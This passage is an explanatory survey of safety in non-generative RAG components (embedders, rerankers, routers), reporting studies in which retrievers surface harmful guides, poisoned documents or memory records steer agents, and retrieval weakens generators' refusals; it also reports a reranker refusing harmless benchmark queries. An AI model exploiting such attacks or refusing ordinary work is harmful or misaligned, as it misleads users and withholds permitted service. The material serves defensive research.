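# Should embedding models, rerankers and other non-generative AI components carry safety behavior?

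## What would safety behavior mean for a component that writes nothing?

Many products that look like a single AI model are pipelines, also called compound AI systems, in which several models and programs handle a request in turn. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) describes their building blocks as AI models, ordinary algorithms and external tools. Explicit control logic determines which part handles an input, what context that part receives and how the results combine. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a widely used kind of pipeline, the system fetches documents relevant to a user's question and gives them to a language model, which answers from them.

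Developers usually train only that last language model, the generator, to refuse. They fine-tune it on harmful queries paired with refusals (Xue, Qi and colleagues, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, 2026). *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes the typical refusal as a fixed apology followed by a statement of inability, and reports that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful instructions opened with "I cannot provide information". The other parts of a pipeline output a list of numbers, a score, an ordering or the name of a tool, none of which can contain an apology. The form a safeguard could take in such a part depends on what the part does.

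### One request, part by part

Suppose an employee asks her company's assistant how many vacation days she can carry over into next year, and tells it to book Friday off. The assistant needs the leave policy to answer the question and calendar access to book the day off.

An embedding model first turns her question into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that similar items have vectors close together. The company has already run the same model over its own files, which it can do in advance because a document's vector does not depend on the question. *Comparative Analysis of Neural Retriever-Reranker Pipelines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation over Knowledge Graphs* (2026) contrasts this with rerankers, which must run while the user waits. A current example of an embedding model is Google's Gemini Embedding 2, which Choi and Duerig (2026) announced in March 2026 in *Gemini Embedding 2*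 as a model for text, images, video, audio and documents. Its vectors are 3,072 numbers long, according to Google Cloud's product page, *Gemini Embedding 2*.

The retriever compares the question's vector with the stored document vectors and returns the closest few documents. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write this as R(q, D) = Top-k of σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)), where E is the embedding model, σ the similarity function, q the query, and D the collection of documents Dᵢ. A reranker then uses the text of the question and of each candidate to put the candidates in a better order.

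A tool router takes the request and a list of available tools and outputs the name of one, in this case the calendar. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) groups tool choice with reranking and spam filtering as bounded decisions. According to the paper, a specialized model can make these decisions in 10 to 70 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes half a second to five seconds. A model router makes a similar choice among language models. It estimates a property of the request, such as its difficulty or domain, and sends the request to one model before any of them has answered. The order of the parts varies between products, and many have no router.

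Last comes the generator. It takes the question, the selected documents and the operator's instructions, and it writes the answer.

### What a similarity score measures

Most retrievers that work with vectors compare them by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, or by a close relative of it. The calculation multiplies the vectors number by number, adds up the products and divides by the two lengths. A toy case with two numbers per vector shows all of it. Let the query be (0.6, 0.8), and let the collection hold three documents at (0.8, 0.6), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Every one of these vectors has length 1, so the division changes nothing:

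- For (0.8, 0.6) the cosine is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.
- For (0, 1) it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.80.
- For (1, 0) it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60.

A retriever set to fetch two documents returns the two with the highest scores, for example 0.96 and 0.80. It would still return two if the best score in the collection were 0.10, because some documents are always closer than the rest.

Training determines what "close" means. *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from Alibaba. Each training example consists of a task instruction, a query, a relevant document and several irrelevant ones, and the labels record only relevance. The loss is −log(e^(s⁺/T) / Z), where s⁺ is the cosine between the query and the relevant document, T is a constant that sets how sharply the model must discriminate, and Z adds up the same exponential for the relevant document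 and its competitors. The loss falls as the relevant document's cosine rises relative to the others.

So the score can't show whether a document is harmful, false or not permitted. The document at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 whether it is a recipe for a poison, a misstatement of the leave policy or a colleague's medical file.

These gaps have different causes, which affects what can be done about them. Harmfulness is at least partly a property of the text, so a vector may well carry traces of it, and a different training objective might make the score respond to them. Falsity is harder to detect. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, planted records in an AI agent's memory, including one that said the user had 15 Spotify playlists when the true number was 20. The wording doesn't reveal the error, so a filter would already need the right answer to catch it. Permission is not in the text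 at all. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) explains that a guardrail that scores the word overlap between an agent's reply and retrieved records can't establish authorization, because that depends on the task and the policy. Cosine scores have the same limitation, since two employees who type the same question produce the same vector and get the same scores, whatever each is allowed to read.

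### How a reranker differs

An embedding model processes the query and the document separately, and their vectors are compared only afterward, by cosine similarity. A reranker processes both texts together, so it can detect that a passage mentions vacation days but not carrying them over. This requires a new computation for each candidate at request time, so rerankers usually process only the retriever's short list.

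Many rerankers are now language models with a narrow prompt. The reranker described in *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) receives an instruction, a query and a document, and must judge whether the document meets the requirements, with "yes" and "no" as the only possible answers. The program doesn't show anyone the answer, but uses the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the relevance score. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. A "no" means that the document does not match, not that the model is refusing. The operator defines relevance in the instruction and could in principle add a safety condition, but testing would be needed to show whether the model applies it reliably.

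Other rerankers order a whole list at once. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) gave OpenAI's chat models a set of numbered passages and asked them to return only the numbers, in order of relevance. *FRESCO* (2026), a benchmark for rerankers, uses nearly the same prompt with 20 passages. A chat model in this role may have had plenty of refusal training, but the format excludes refusal, because the program that reads the ranking would treat an apology as a malformed answer.

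### Four ways that harm arises

The simplest source of harm is a user who asks for something harmful. The retriever can help such a user without the generator, because the passage it finds may already contain the instructions. In *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025) tested six retrievers on such requests, and all six could find matching harmful passages.

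In corpus poisoning, the harmful input is a document rather than the user's query. An attacker plants a text in the searchable collection so that the retriever will fetch it and the answer will change. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the attacker does not need to touch the model or the prompt that the user sees. The planted text may contain a false claim, such as a wrong number of vacation days, or an instruction for the generator to follow.

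A third kind of harm is showing a user something she is not allowed to see, which can happen even when the question and the document are both unobjectionable. Xu and colleagues use the term "protected knowledge" for content that may support an answer but that the system must not reveal beyond limits set by a policy. For example, payroll staff may read a salary file, but showing it to a colleague outside payroll would be a breach. On a Microsoft blog, gia_mondragon (2025) wrote that RAG applications stay safe only when every response complies with the permissions already set on the files.

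Safety can also weaken without an attacker or a forbidden file. Tran and colleagues cite work in which adding retrieval made models refuse less often, apparently because they relied more on the retrieved text than on their safety training. Xu and colleagues similarly describe unsafe output from a model and documents that were each safe on their own.

A safeguard against one of these may do nothing about the others. For example, a filter that blocks questions about explosives will let through both the question about vacation days and the forged leave policy.

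### Four things a component could do

A reranker can abstain instead of returning a ranking. *Towards Trustworthy Reranking* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Faysse and colleagues, 2024) adds such a mechanism to existing rerankers. It computes a confidence value from the relevance scores alone, such as the highest score, the spread of the scores or the gap between the top two. In a more elaborate version, a linear regression predicts the quality of the ranking from the sorted scores. If the confidence exceeds a threshold, the system returns the ranking. Otherwise, it returns a separate abstention symbol.

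This is the closest a ranking component can come to refusing. The separate symbol matters because an empty list could also mean that the collection holds nothing on the subject, whereas a distinct symbol lets the next component notify the user that the system declined. However, the mechanism responds to uncertainty, which is a poor proxy for harm. A request for a poison recipe that almost perfectly matches a stored recipe would get a high score and pass. A safety version would need a signal other than confidence.

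A component can rank a suspicious document lower. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li and Chen, 2026) estimates each document's trustworthiness from user feedback and from its agreements and conflicts with other documents, then ranks documents by α × trust + (1 − α) × similarity. With α at 0.5, a document with similarity 0.96 and trust 0.1 scores 0.53, so it ranks below one with similarity 0.80 and trust 0.9, which scores 0.85.

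A weighted sum of this kind cannot exclude a document outright, as Karunanidhi showed for his own product. At the product's default weights, a document from an untrusted channel still ranked above a trusted one if its similarity score was 0.175 higher. When he raised the weight on trust until the required lead was 0.544, untrusted documents were in effect excluded, because some trusted record nearly always scored within that distance. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) excludes documents explicitly, dropping any with a trust score below 0.35. Provenance (where the document came from) makes up 0.45 of that score, so a clean document with a correct source label can never fall below the threshold.

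A router's equivalent of demotion is redirection. It could send a doubtful request to a more cautious model, or offer a tool that can view the calendar without changing it. With demotion or redirection, unlike refusal, the user gets an answer and may never learn that the component intervened.

A component can **pass a risk flag onward**. Li and Chen also write each document's trust score into the generator's prompt and tell the generator to rely more on higher-scoring documents. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) applies a similar idea to the user's request. A preliminary check refuses clearly high-risk requests and forwards the rest to the main model with added safety context. A flag leaves the decision to a later component, so its value depends on how that component responds.

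A search component can **enforce permissions**. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search* describes a service whose index stores permission data next to each document. When a query arrives, the service checks the user's identity, groups and roles, and returns only the documents that user may see. Microsoft's overview of document-level access describes a simpler version, in which the application passes the user's identity as a string and a filter excludes every document that doesn't match. Neither version estimates risk. The filter applies a rule to information that the similarity score lacks, and it works only as well as the permission data attached to the files. Like a refusal, it withholds the document however the user phrases the question. But if forbidden files are just left out of the results, the user isn't told that anything was withheld. The filter's decision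 also depends on who is asking, while a generator's refusal usually depends on what the request contains.

### Two rival designs

These behaviors can go into a pipeline in two different ways. *Defense in depth* places several checks at different stages, so that one failure is not enough to cause harm. The embedding model might keep harmful queries away from harmful passages, the reranker might demote doubtful sources, the router might withhold a dangerous tool, and the generator could still refuse. *TriShieldRAG* follows this plan with three successive "rings" of defense. The other way is the *surface-complete stack* that Xu and colleagues call for, which has an explicit control wherever an attacker can act: on the stored knowledge, on retrieval, on the retrieved text once it is in the prompt, and on the release of private content. They would test each control separately against an attacker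 who knows how it works.

The *single checkpoint* is one enforced check that every request, document or action of a given kind must pass. The embedding model can then keep measuring similarity, and the reranker relevance, without either having to judge risk. Microsoft's permission filter can serve as the checkpoint for documents. Gravara and colleagues describe a similar design, which they call a guardrail, in which filters before and after the model enforce safety rules independently of it, so an operator can audit or update the rules without modifying the model. A pipeline may have separate checkpoints for documents and actions and still follow this design, provided that no document or action can bypass its check.

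## Do embedding models and rerankers serve harmful requests today?

Embedding models do serve harmful requests. Two studies have tested 14 of them on openly harmful requests, and every model returned the matching harmful passage among its top five results for at least a quarter of the requests. Rerankers are harder to judge because there appears to be no published test of them on harmful requests. A few recent rerankers do refuse some queries, including harmless ones.

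### A collection with 520 harmful guides

The main evidence is AdvBench-IR, a test that BehnamGhader and colleagues built from an existing list of 520 harmful requests. The requests cover hacking, weapons and drugs, misinformation, harassment and other illegal activity. A language model with weak safeguards wrote a matching guide for each request. The researchers cut the guides into 1,796 short passages and mixed them with passages from Wikipedia. They then ran each request through six retrievers and recorded how often a passage from its guide came first (top-1) or among the first five (top-5). For comparison, they ran the same retrievers on ordinary factual questions, including the NaturalQuestions set.

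| Retriever | Matching harmful passage, top-1 (%) | Matching harmful passage, top-5 (%) | Any harmful passage in first place (%) | NaturalQuestions, top-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 15.96 | 34.42 | 43.08 | 66.54 |
| Contriever | 50.19 | 71.92 | 90.77 | 66.51 |
| LLM2Vec | 61.35 | 81.92 | 99.04 | 75.87 |
| NV-Embed | 59.04 | 78.46 | 97.50 | 78.84 |
| Promptriever | 49.23 | 78.08 | 99.42 | 73.85 |
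| BGE-en-icl | 52.69 | 78.46 | 93.85 | 80.66 |

DPR and Contriever are older, smaller models. The other four started out as large language models, which their developers then trained further for retrieval.

The top-1 column understates the problem. The list of requests is repetitive, with 24 of them about bombs, and a retriever that returns a bomb guide written for a different bomb request is counted as missing. The fourth column counts any harmful passage, and five of the six retrievers exceed 90% on it. The top-5 column matters more for RAG because the generator usually receives several passages. On weapons and drugs, BGE-en-icl ranked the matching passage first for 25% of requests but in the top five for 78%. Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 67.12% of the requests when its prompt included ten retrieved passages.

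BehnamGhader and colleagues describe harmful and benign retrieval skill as strongly correlated but give no coefficient. In their results, scores for harmful requests and NaturalQuestions correlate at about 0.68 for top-5 and only about 0.48 for top-1. These correlations are at most suggestive, because they cover only six retrievers and DPR's low score accounts for much of the pattern. Contriever beats Promptriever at top-1 on harmful requests but does worse on both benign sets.

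A second experiment tested how precisely a user can select one harmful guide from several similar ones. The researchers took 50 of the requests and generated ten different guides for each, such as ten ways to shoplift. They then wrote a detailed query describing what set each guide apart and gave these queries to Promptriever, a retrieval model trained to follow instructions about what counts as relevant. The intended guide had an average rank of 2.09, where 0 is first place, so on average about two other passages ranked above it. A user could therefore ask for a method that fits the materials or circumstances at hand.

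The biggest weakness of both experiments is that a machine wrote the harmful passages. BehnamGhader and colleagues acknowledge that retrievers may favor such text. The passages are also unusually easy to retrieve, since each one directly answers a particular request and few Wikipedia passages match that request as well. A real collection would also hold news reports, warnings and prevention advice on the same subjects, and some of these would rank above the guides. The percentages are therefore probably too high for real collections. But the basic finding doesn't depend on machine-written text, because a similarity score doesn't rank a human-written guide lower for being harmful. Ordinary sources also contain such material. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) found that models gave more harmful answers when a retrieved document contained the requested information, even if the document came from Wikipedia.

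### Newer models

In *LLM2Vec-Gen*, BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2026) reran AdvBench-IR on embedding models made from four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-3 language models. They used the same recipe for all four, which makes the comparison cleaner than one between six retrievers with different histories. The share of requests with the matching harmful passage in the top five rose with size, from 31.5% at 0.6 billion parameters to 46.7%, 50.8% and finally 54.2% at 8 billion. The average score on ten standard retrieval tasks also rose, from 34.9 at 1.7 billion parameters to 42.7 at 8 billion.

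These percentages are below the 81.92% for LLM2Vec in the earlier study, but the Qwen-3 versions are weaker retrievers in general because they were not trained on labeled pairs of queries and relevant documents. The lower percentages therefore don't show that safety has improved. There appear to be no published results on how the leading commercial embedding models of 2026, such as Gemini Embedding 2, handle harmful requests.

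### Why the safety training did not carry over

LLM2Vec and Promptriever had the two highest rates of putting a harmful passage first, 99.04% and 99.42%, even though both started from a version of Llama 3.1 that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. The six retrievers differ in too many ways to conclude from this that the safety training made things worse, but it clearly did not help much.

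The training objective is a likely explanation. Retrievers usually learn through contrastive training, as with the Qwen3 Embedding loss. If a training example contained a request for a poison recipe, the matching recipe and one unrelated passage, the model would be trained to score the recipe higher. With the constant T set to 0.1, and a cosine of 0.8 between the request and the recipe and 0.4 between the request and the other passage, the loss is −log(e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁴)), or about 0.02. If the model instead gave both passages a cosine of 0.4, the loss would rise to log 2, or about 0.69, and the next training step would push the request back toward the recipe. The formula has no option for "none of these," so declining can never be the right answer. Even if the training data contained no harmful requests, the model would learn to match requests to passages in general, with no exception for harmful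 ones.

Safety training also works by changing which words a language model writes after a harmful request, and a retriever writes none. In *LLM2Vec-Gen*, BehnamGhader and colleagues argue that contrastive training discards what the model would have said. They instead left the language model's weights unchanged and trained a small addition so that the vector represented the model's probable reply rather than the request. For a harmful request, the probable reply is a refusal, which resembles a harmful guide less than the request does. The top-5 rate fell from 46.7% to 36.2% for the 1.7-billion version and from 54.2% to 45.0% for the largest. This suggests that retrieval can use some of the language model's safety training, although a rate of 45% is still unsafe.

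Factual knowledge seems to suffer in a similar way. *Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) compared 12 retrievers and rerankers with the language models they came from. Each question gave the start of a factual text and four possible continuations, three of them made false by a small change, such as "Wireless Bill" for "Telegraph Bill." A language model's answer was the continuation to which it assigned the highest probability, a retriever's was the one with the highest cosine similarity, and a reranker's was the one with the highest relevance score. The language models typically got 60% to 70% right and the retrievers 25% to 35%, where guessing would give 25%. Rerankers sometimes did better than retrievers but stayed well below their base models. Across the 12 pairs, accuracy dropped by 12 to 43 percentage points, with a median of 28.

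In a harder version with 1,000 continuations, the best retriever still picked the true one 26.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% when there were four. Guessing among 1,000 would succeed 0.1% of the time, so the retriever was evidently very good at finding the right subject, but it couldn't tell a true sentence from a nearly identical false one.

Wu and colleagues conclude that training for retrieval erodes factual knowledge. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because it changes the method of answering along with the model. A language model reads the opening and the continuation together, whereas a retriever compresses each into a separate vector, so some knowledge might remain in the weights without affecting the score. They also had GPT-4.1 rephrase the true continuations to look as unlike the query as possible, and accuracy on previously correct questions fell to around 30%.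 This drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because the retriever had been right only a third of the time and many of its correct answers were probably lucky.

### Knowing without acting

An embedding model may likewise represent harmfulness, meaning its vectors differ between harmful and harmless texts, and still rank a harmful passage first.

*Safe-Embed* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models of that period for such differences. It used 250 pairs of similar prompts, one safe and one unsafe, and adjusted the cosine similarity so that 0 meant no closer than two random prompts and 1 meant identical. Lower values therefore meant better separation. Pairs involving figurative language averaged 0.36, those involving words with two meanings 0.42, and those in which only the context made a prompt safe 0.59. For example, most of the models gave similar embeddings to prompts about stealing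 a car in the video game GTA 4 and stealing a real car. On a second set, where GPT-4 had rewritten unsafe prompts into safe ones, larger models in one family separated the pairs better than smaller ones, and a model built from a large language model separated them best.

So the vectors do reflect many of these differences. But the distance between two prompts doesn't show which one is harmful, or even that the distance is due to harm. For example, prompts about gutting a fish and gutting a human differ in subject as well as in safety.

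*ATEB* (Han, Palma Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested whether embedding models can judge safety directly. Two Google embedding models had to match texts to safety labels, with the similarity score used as a classifier. They scored 55.9% and 54.7% on BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers marked safe or unsafe, where guessing gives 50%. Both scored exactly 50% on a second set, HH-RLHF. When Han and colleagues trained a model on safety examples, it reached 68.5% on BeaverTails but only 51.0% on HH-RLHF, so the skill barely transferred. When the model was given general retrieval training before the safety training, its BeaverTails score fell to 56.5%. That fits the idea that training for relevance makes models worse at judging safety, though it is one result with one small model.

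Near-chance results like these suggest that cosine similarity captures little information about harm, even if the vectors contain it. A separate classifier trained on the same vectors might find it. Encoding harm could even make harmful passages rank higher. If a vector encodes that a request is about wrongdoing, the request shares that feature with every harmful guide in the collection, which raises their cosine similarity. This might partly explain why the retrievers so often put a harmful passage first, even when it was the wrong one.

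### Do rerankers ever refuse?

A reranker made from a language model is better placed than a retriever to detect harm, but whether harm affects its ranking depends on what it is asked to judge. *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (2025) describes a social media system that shows a language model two posts at a time and asks which is more harmful. The system uses these comparisons to score each post and moves harmful posts down the feed. This system ranks by harm, whereas a normal reranker is asked only about relevance.

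Adding a safety condition to the relevance question is less straightforward. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) instructed GPT-4o to give a score of 0 to passages with harmful content that was irrelevant to the query, and not to give top scores to passages with random, unrelated text. With these instructions, the model was fooled by fewer manipulated passages, but its scores also moved further from human relevance judgments. The instructions also wouldn't lower the score of a bomb guide for a user who asks for one, because the guide is relevant to that query.

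Refusals do happen, however. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (Gruber, 2026) tested 19 decision models, a new type of model that answers yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions with probabilities and writes no text. Two of them left some queries unanswered. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused 142 of 6,003 queries (2.4%), and Google's content filter blocked 6.8% of the queries to Gemini Decision 1 because of words in the candidate passages. When GPT-6 Luna refuses, the whole request fails and the pipeline gets no scores for any candidate.

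These refusals had little to do with harm. All the queries came from well-known public benchmarks, and GPT-6 Luna's highest refusal rate, 17.5%, was on a set of math questions. It refused the same queries on every retry, but shuffling the candidates changed which queries it refused. In a pilot, it also refused 19 of 300 queries about scientific claims in one request format and none of the 300 in two others. Gruber did not test harmful requests, so it is unknown whether either model would decline to rank bomb-making guides. Provider-side filters can also reject harmless text outside reranking. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) reports that two of six model providers rejected long prompts made up of ordinary encyclopedia text.

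Like the abstaining rerankers described earlier, some retrieval tools decline because the results match poorly, not because the request is harmful. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), one version of a search tool refuses when a standard reranker gives even the best passage a low score.

### Is finding the guide a fault?

A retriever that returns what the user asked for is arguably working as designed, and some users have good reason to ask for harmful content. A content moderator who searches for posts encouraging drunk driving needs to find those posts. This is a good argument against calling the AdvBench-IR results a malfunction, but it doesn't show that a product for the general public should pass on the retrieved text. The example suggests that this decision requires information about the user and their purpose, which the embedding model lacks.

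The same material may also be easy to find with a web search. BehnamGhader and colleagues did not compare their six retrievers with a commercial search engine or plain keyword search, so we can't tell from their results how much an embedding model adds to what a determined user could already find. It may add little for public web pages. That reasoning doesn't extend to a private collection, such as a chemical company's laboratory notes, because search engines don't index it. The retrievers might also find matches for the detailed shoplifting and bomb queries where keyword search would fail, but this is a guess without a keyword baseline.

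BehnamGhader and colleagues call for retrievers that cannot carry out malicious requests but keep their ability to serve benign ones. That requires the two abilities to be separable, and the results in *LLM2Vec-Gen* indicate that they are, to a small degree. For the largest model, encoding the probable reply cut harmful retrieval by 9.2 percentage points, while the average score on ordinary retrieval tasks rose slightly, from 42.7 to 43.3.

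## If the generator can refuse, does it matter what is retrieved?

What is retrieved does matter, at least for the models researchers have tested. A retriever that finds bomb-making guides would do little harm in a RAG product if the generator reliably refused harmful requests, but many generators that refuse a harmful question on its own will answer it once the prompt also contains retrieved documents. For some models this happens even when the documents are harmless, so removing harmful documents from the collection isn't a complete solution either.

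Llama 3's 67.12% rate of harmful answers with ten retrieved passages is close to a worst case, because the collection held a guide for every request and the generator only had to repeat it. BehnamGhader and colleagues ran the same test on a Mistral and a Gemma model, and both also gave more harmful answers with the passages than without. Few companies keep such guides in their files, so it would be more useful, though harder, to find out how ordinary documents affect a generator.

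### Ordinary documents

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven language models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without retrieval. A keyword-based retriever fetched the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia, and the prompt told the model to answer only from them. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, then labeled each answer safe or unsafe. Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers with retrieval. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

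Harmful paragraphs explain only a small part of this. Llama Guard 2 and a second model checked the retrieved text, and in 94.7% of cases there was no paragraph that both judged unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for six of the models.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
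| Mistral-7B V0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |

An unsafe document is far more dangerous than a safe one, but unsafe documents are rare, so 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came when the retrieved documents were safe. An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to harmful use, for example by turning a text about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added harmful details from its training, although its instructions were to use only the documents.

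Gemma-7B looks like an exception mostly because it was bad at the task. It refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, usually because it misclassified the documents as irrelevant.

One reason to doubt these results is that some of the sets labeled "safe" may have contained part of an answer, since a paragraph counted as unsafe only if both models objected.

### With and without the answer

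*RAG-Safety-Bench* deals with this problem by fixing which documents each model receives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote harmful questions whose answers appear in particular Wikipedia articles, and the main test uses 346 of these questions. Five open models answered each question under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and random harmless documents. Another model compared each reply with the expected answer. The table gives the percentage of accurate replies. Its last column covers a separate set of harmless questions, again with the answer in the documents.

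| Model | Harmful, no documents | Harmful, answer included | Harmful, topic only | Harmful, random documents | Harmless, answer included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 | 90.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 | 87.8 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 | 84.4 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 | 91.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 | 82.4 |

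A model has to know an answer as well as be willing to give it, so the rise from 6.4% to 41.3% for Llama-3.1-8B doesn't show that it had refused all the other questions. Without documents, these models also answered fewer than 10% of the harmless questions correctly. The last column is a better guide to willingness. When given the answer, Llama-3.1-8B got 87.8% of harmless questions right but only 41.3% of harmful ones, so its refusal training evidently still had some effect. Ministral and Qwen did at least as well on harmful questions as on harmless ones, which suggests that they withheld few answers. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ in more than harmfulness.

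Accuracy also differs from harm. *RAG-Safety-Bench* measured harm separately, counting an answer as unsafe if at least two of three guard classifiers flagged it. These rates were lower than the accuracy rates. Some accurate answers described historical events or nonviolent crimes, which the classifiers tended to let through. Others included the requested information with a remark that it was for educational purposes only. A model may also write dangerous instructions from memory that don't match the expected answer, and these count as harmful but inaccurate.

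Random documents led to the lowest accuracy and the lowest rate of judged harm. In many refusals, the generator cited missing information rather than the danger of the request, so the low harm rate isn't a sign of better judgment. With better documents, the generator might have answered.

Documents that included the answer increased judged harm in every model, but the increase from documents that were on topic but lacked the answer was clear only for Qwen. Qwen refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents. When given documents on the topic, it wrote that they lacked the information and then listed steps anyway.

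### Pages that warn against the act

A document can be on topic and argue against what the user wants to do. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, tested whether such pages make models safer. They collected 1,405 real web pages for 320 harmful requests and rated each page from 1 (opposes the request) to 5 (provides what it asks for). They then gave eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters a harmful request and an instruction to fetch one of the pages. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

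The average score was 1.80 without a page, 2.91 with a page that provided the requested material, and 2.25 with an opposing page, such as a safety warning or a fact-check. The paper's finding that safety-oriented pages increase harmful compliance by 25% refers to the rise in the average score from 1.80 to 2.25, not to the share of harmful answers. Nawal and colleagues report that share only for all pages combined, where answers that scored 3 or more rose from 28.7% to 47.1%.

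The increase also varied widely between models. Scores for the three smaller Qwen2.5 models rose by 0.70 to 0.97 points with opposing pages, while those for the other five rose by only about 0.20 on average. The increase was statistically reliable in five of the eight models, and Gemma-3-12B showed none. Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were also tested in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, with broadly similar results. Harmless but relevant documents had a strong effect on Qwen and little or none on the other two. The Llama score is hard to interpret because 47% of that model's outputs were further tool calls rather than answers. The effect therefore seems real, but it depends heavily on the model.

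When the retrieved page argues against the harmful details in an answer, those details apparently come from the model's memory. Nawal and colleagues examined cases in which an opposing page had raised the scores of two Qwen models, and found that about 90% of the three-word sequences in the answers did not appear on the page. In one case, a model that had refused to write a bomb threat wrote one after fetching a page about how fire wardens should respond to bomb threats.

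### Content, length, relevance or tool use?

These experiments allow a comparison of four possible causes.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it, or its limits |
|---|---|---|
| The documents contain the harmful answer | Adding the answer increased judged harm in all five models in *RAG-Safety-Bench* | Most of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers in the test by An and colleagues came with safe documents |
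| The prompt is longer | More documents led to more unsafe answers in the test by An and colleagues | Random documents gave the lowest rate of harm in *RAG-Safety-Bench* |
| The documents are relevant | Opposing pages raised the score by 0.45 if they were on topic and lowered it by 0.10 if they were not, as Nawal and colleagues found | The effect was small or absent in most models outside the Qwen family |
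| The model uses a tool | Scores were 0.22 higher when the harmful request itself triggered the fetch, as Nawal and colleagues found | The same tool call with an off-topic page left scores near the level without retrieval |

Length alone is the easiest of these to rule out, at least for prompts with a handful of documents. The additional documents in the test by An and colleagues were also relevant to the question, so that test can't separate length from relevance. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, refusals for lack of information could still be hiding a small effect of length. Long prompts can also cause a different problem when the harmful aim is spread across the text. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Both were safe every time when the harmful request was explicit, but when they had to piece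 it together from fragments, 18% of one model's answers and 45% of the other's were unsafe.

Relevance has more direct support. Nawal and colleagues measured the probability that Qwen2.5-7B would begin its answer with a word typical of refusals. It was 0.83 without a page and 0.18 with an opposing page. When GPT-4o rewrote the pages to replace the harmful terms with neutral placeholders but keep the warnings, the probability rose to 0.65. An unrelated page, fetched with the same tool call, gave 0.77. So most of the drop comes from the subject of the page, not from its warnings or the tool call. However, the paper describes the sample as 50 requests on which the opposing page had raised the score, yet counts only 26 such requests for this model in the pool they came from.

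Tool use seems to add a smaller effect of its own. The average score was 2.66 when the model fetched the page in response to the harmful request, and 2.44 when it fetched the page for a harmless request that came before the harmful one, although the model had the same text in both cases. Nawal and colleagues call this commitment bias, in which a model that has already acted on a request is less likely to refuse it.

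The paper models the rise in the harm score as a sum, ΔH = α + βB + γs, where α is the effect of a relevant page. B is 1 if the harmful request triggers the fetch and 0 if the fetch comes earlier, and s runs from 0 for an opposing page to 1 for one that provides the material. The paper's averages give β = 0.22 and γ = 2.91 − 2.25 = 0.66. An opposing page fetched on request raised the score by 0.45 in total, which leaves about 0.23 for α. The split is approximate because pages with different stances also differ in length, source and wording.

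Two more studies point to the agent setup. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found lower refusal rates on four benchmarks once models could retrieve information, and prompts that asked for safe behavior recovered only part of the loss. It attributes the drop to instructions to search and summarize, which steer the model toward completing the task. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) derives a refusal signal from the average difference between the model's internal states for harmful and harmless requests, then checks how strongly each part of an agent's prompt affects that signal. It points to the tool specifications, which tell the model what tools it has. If so, refusal may weaken before the model has retrieved anything.

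### How much would a document filter help?

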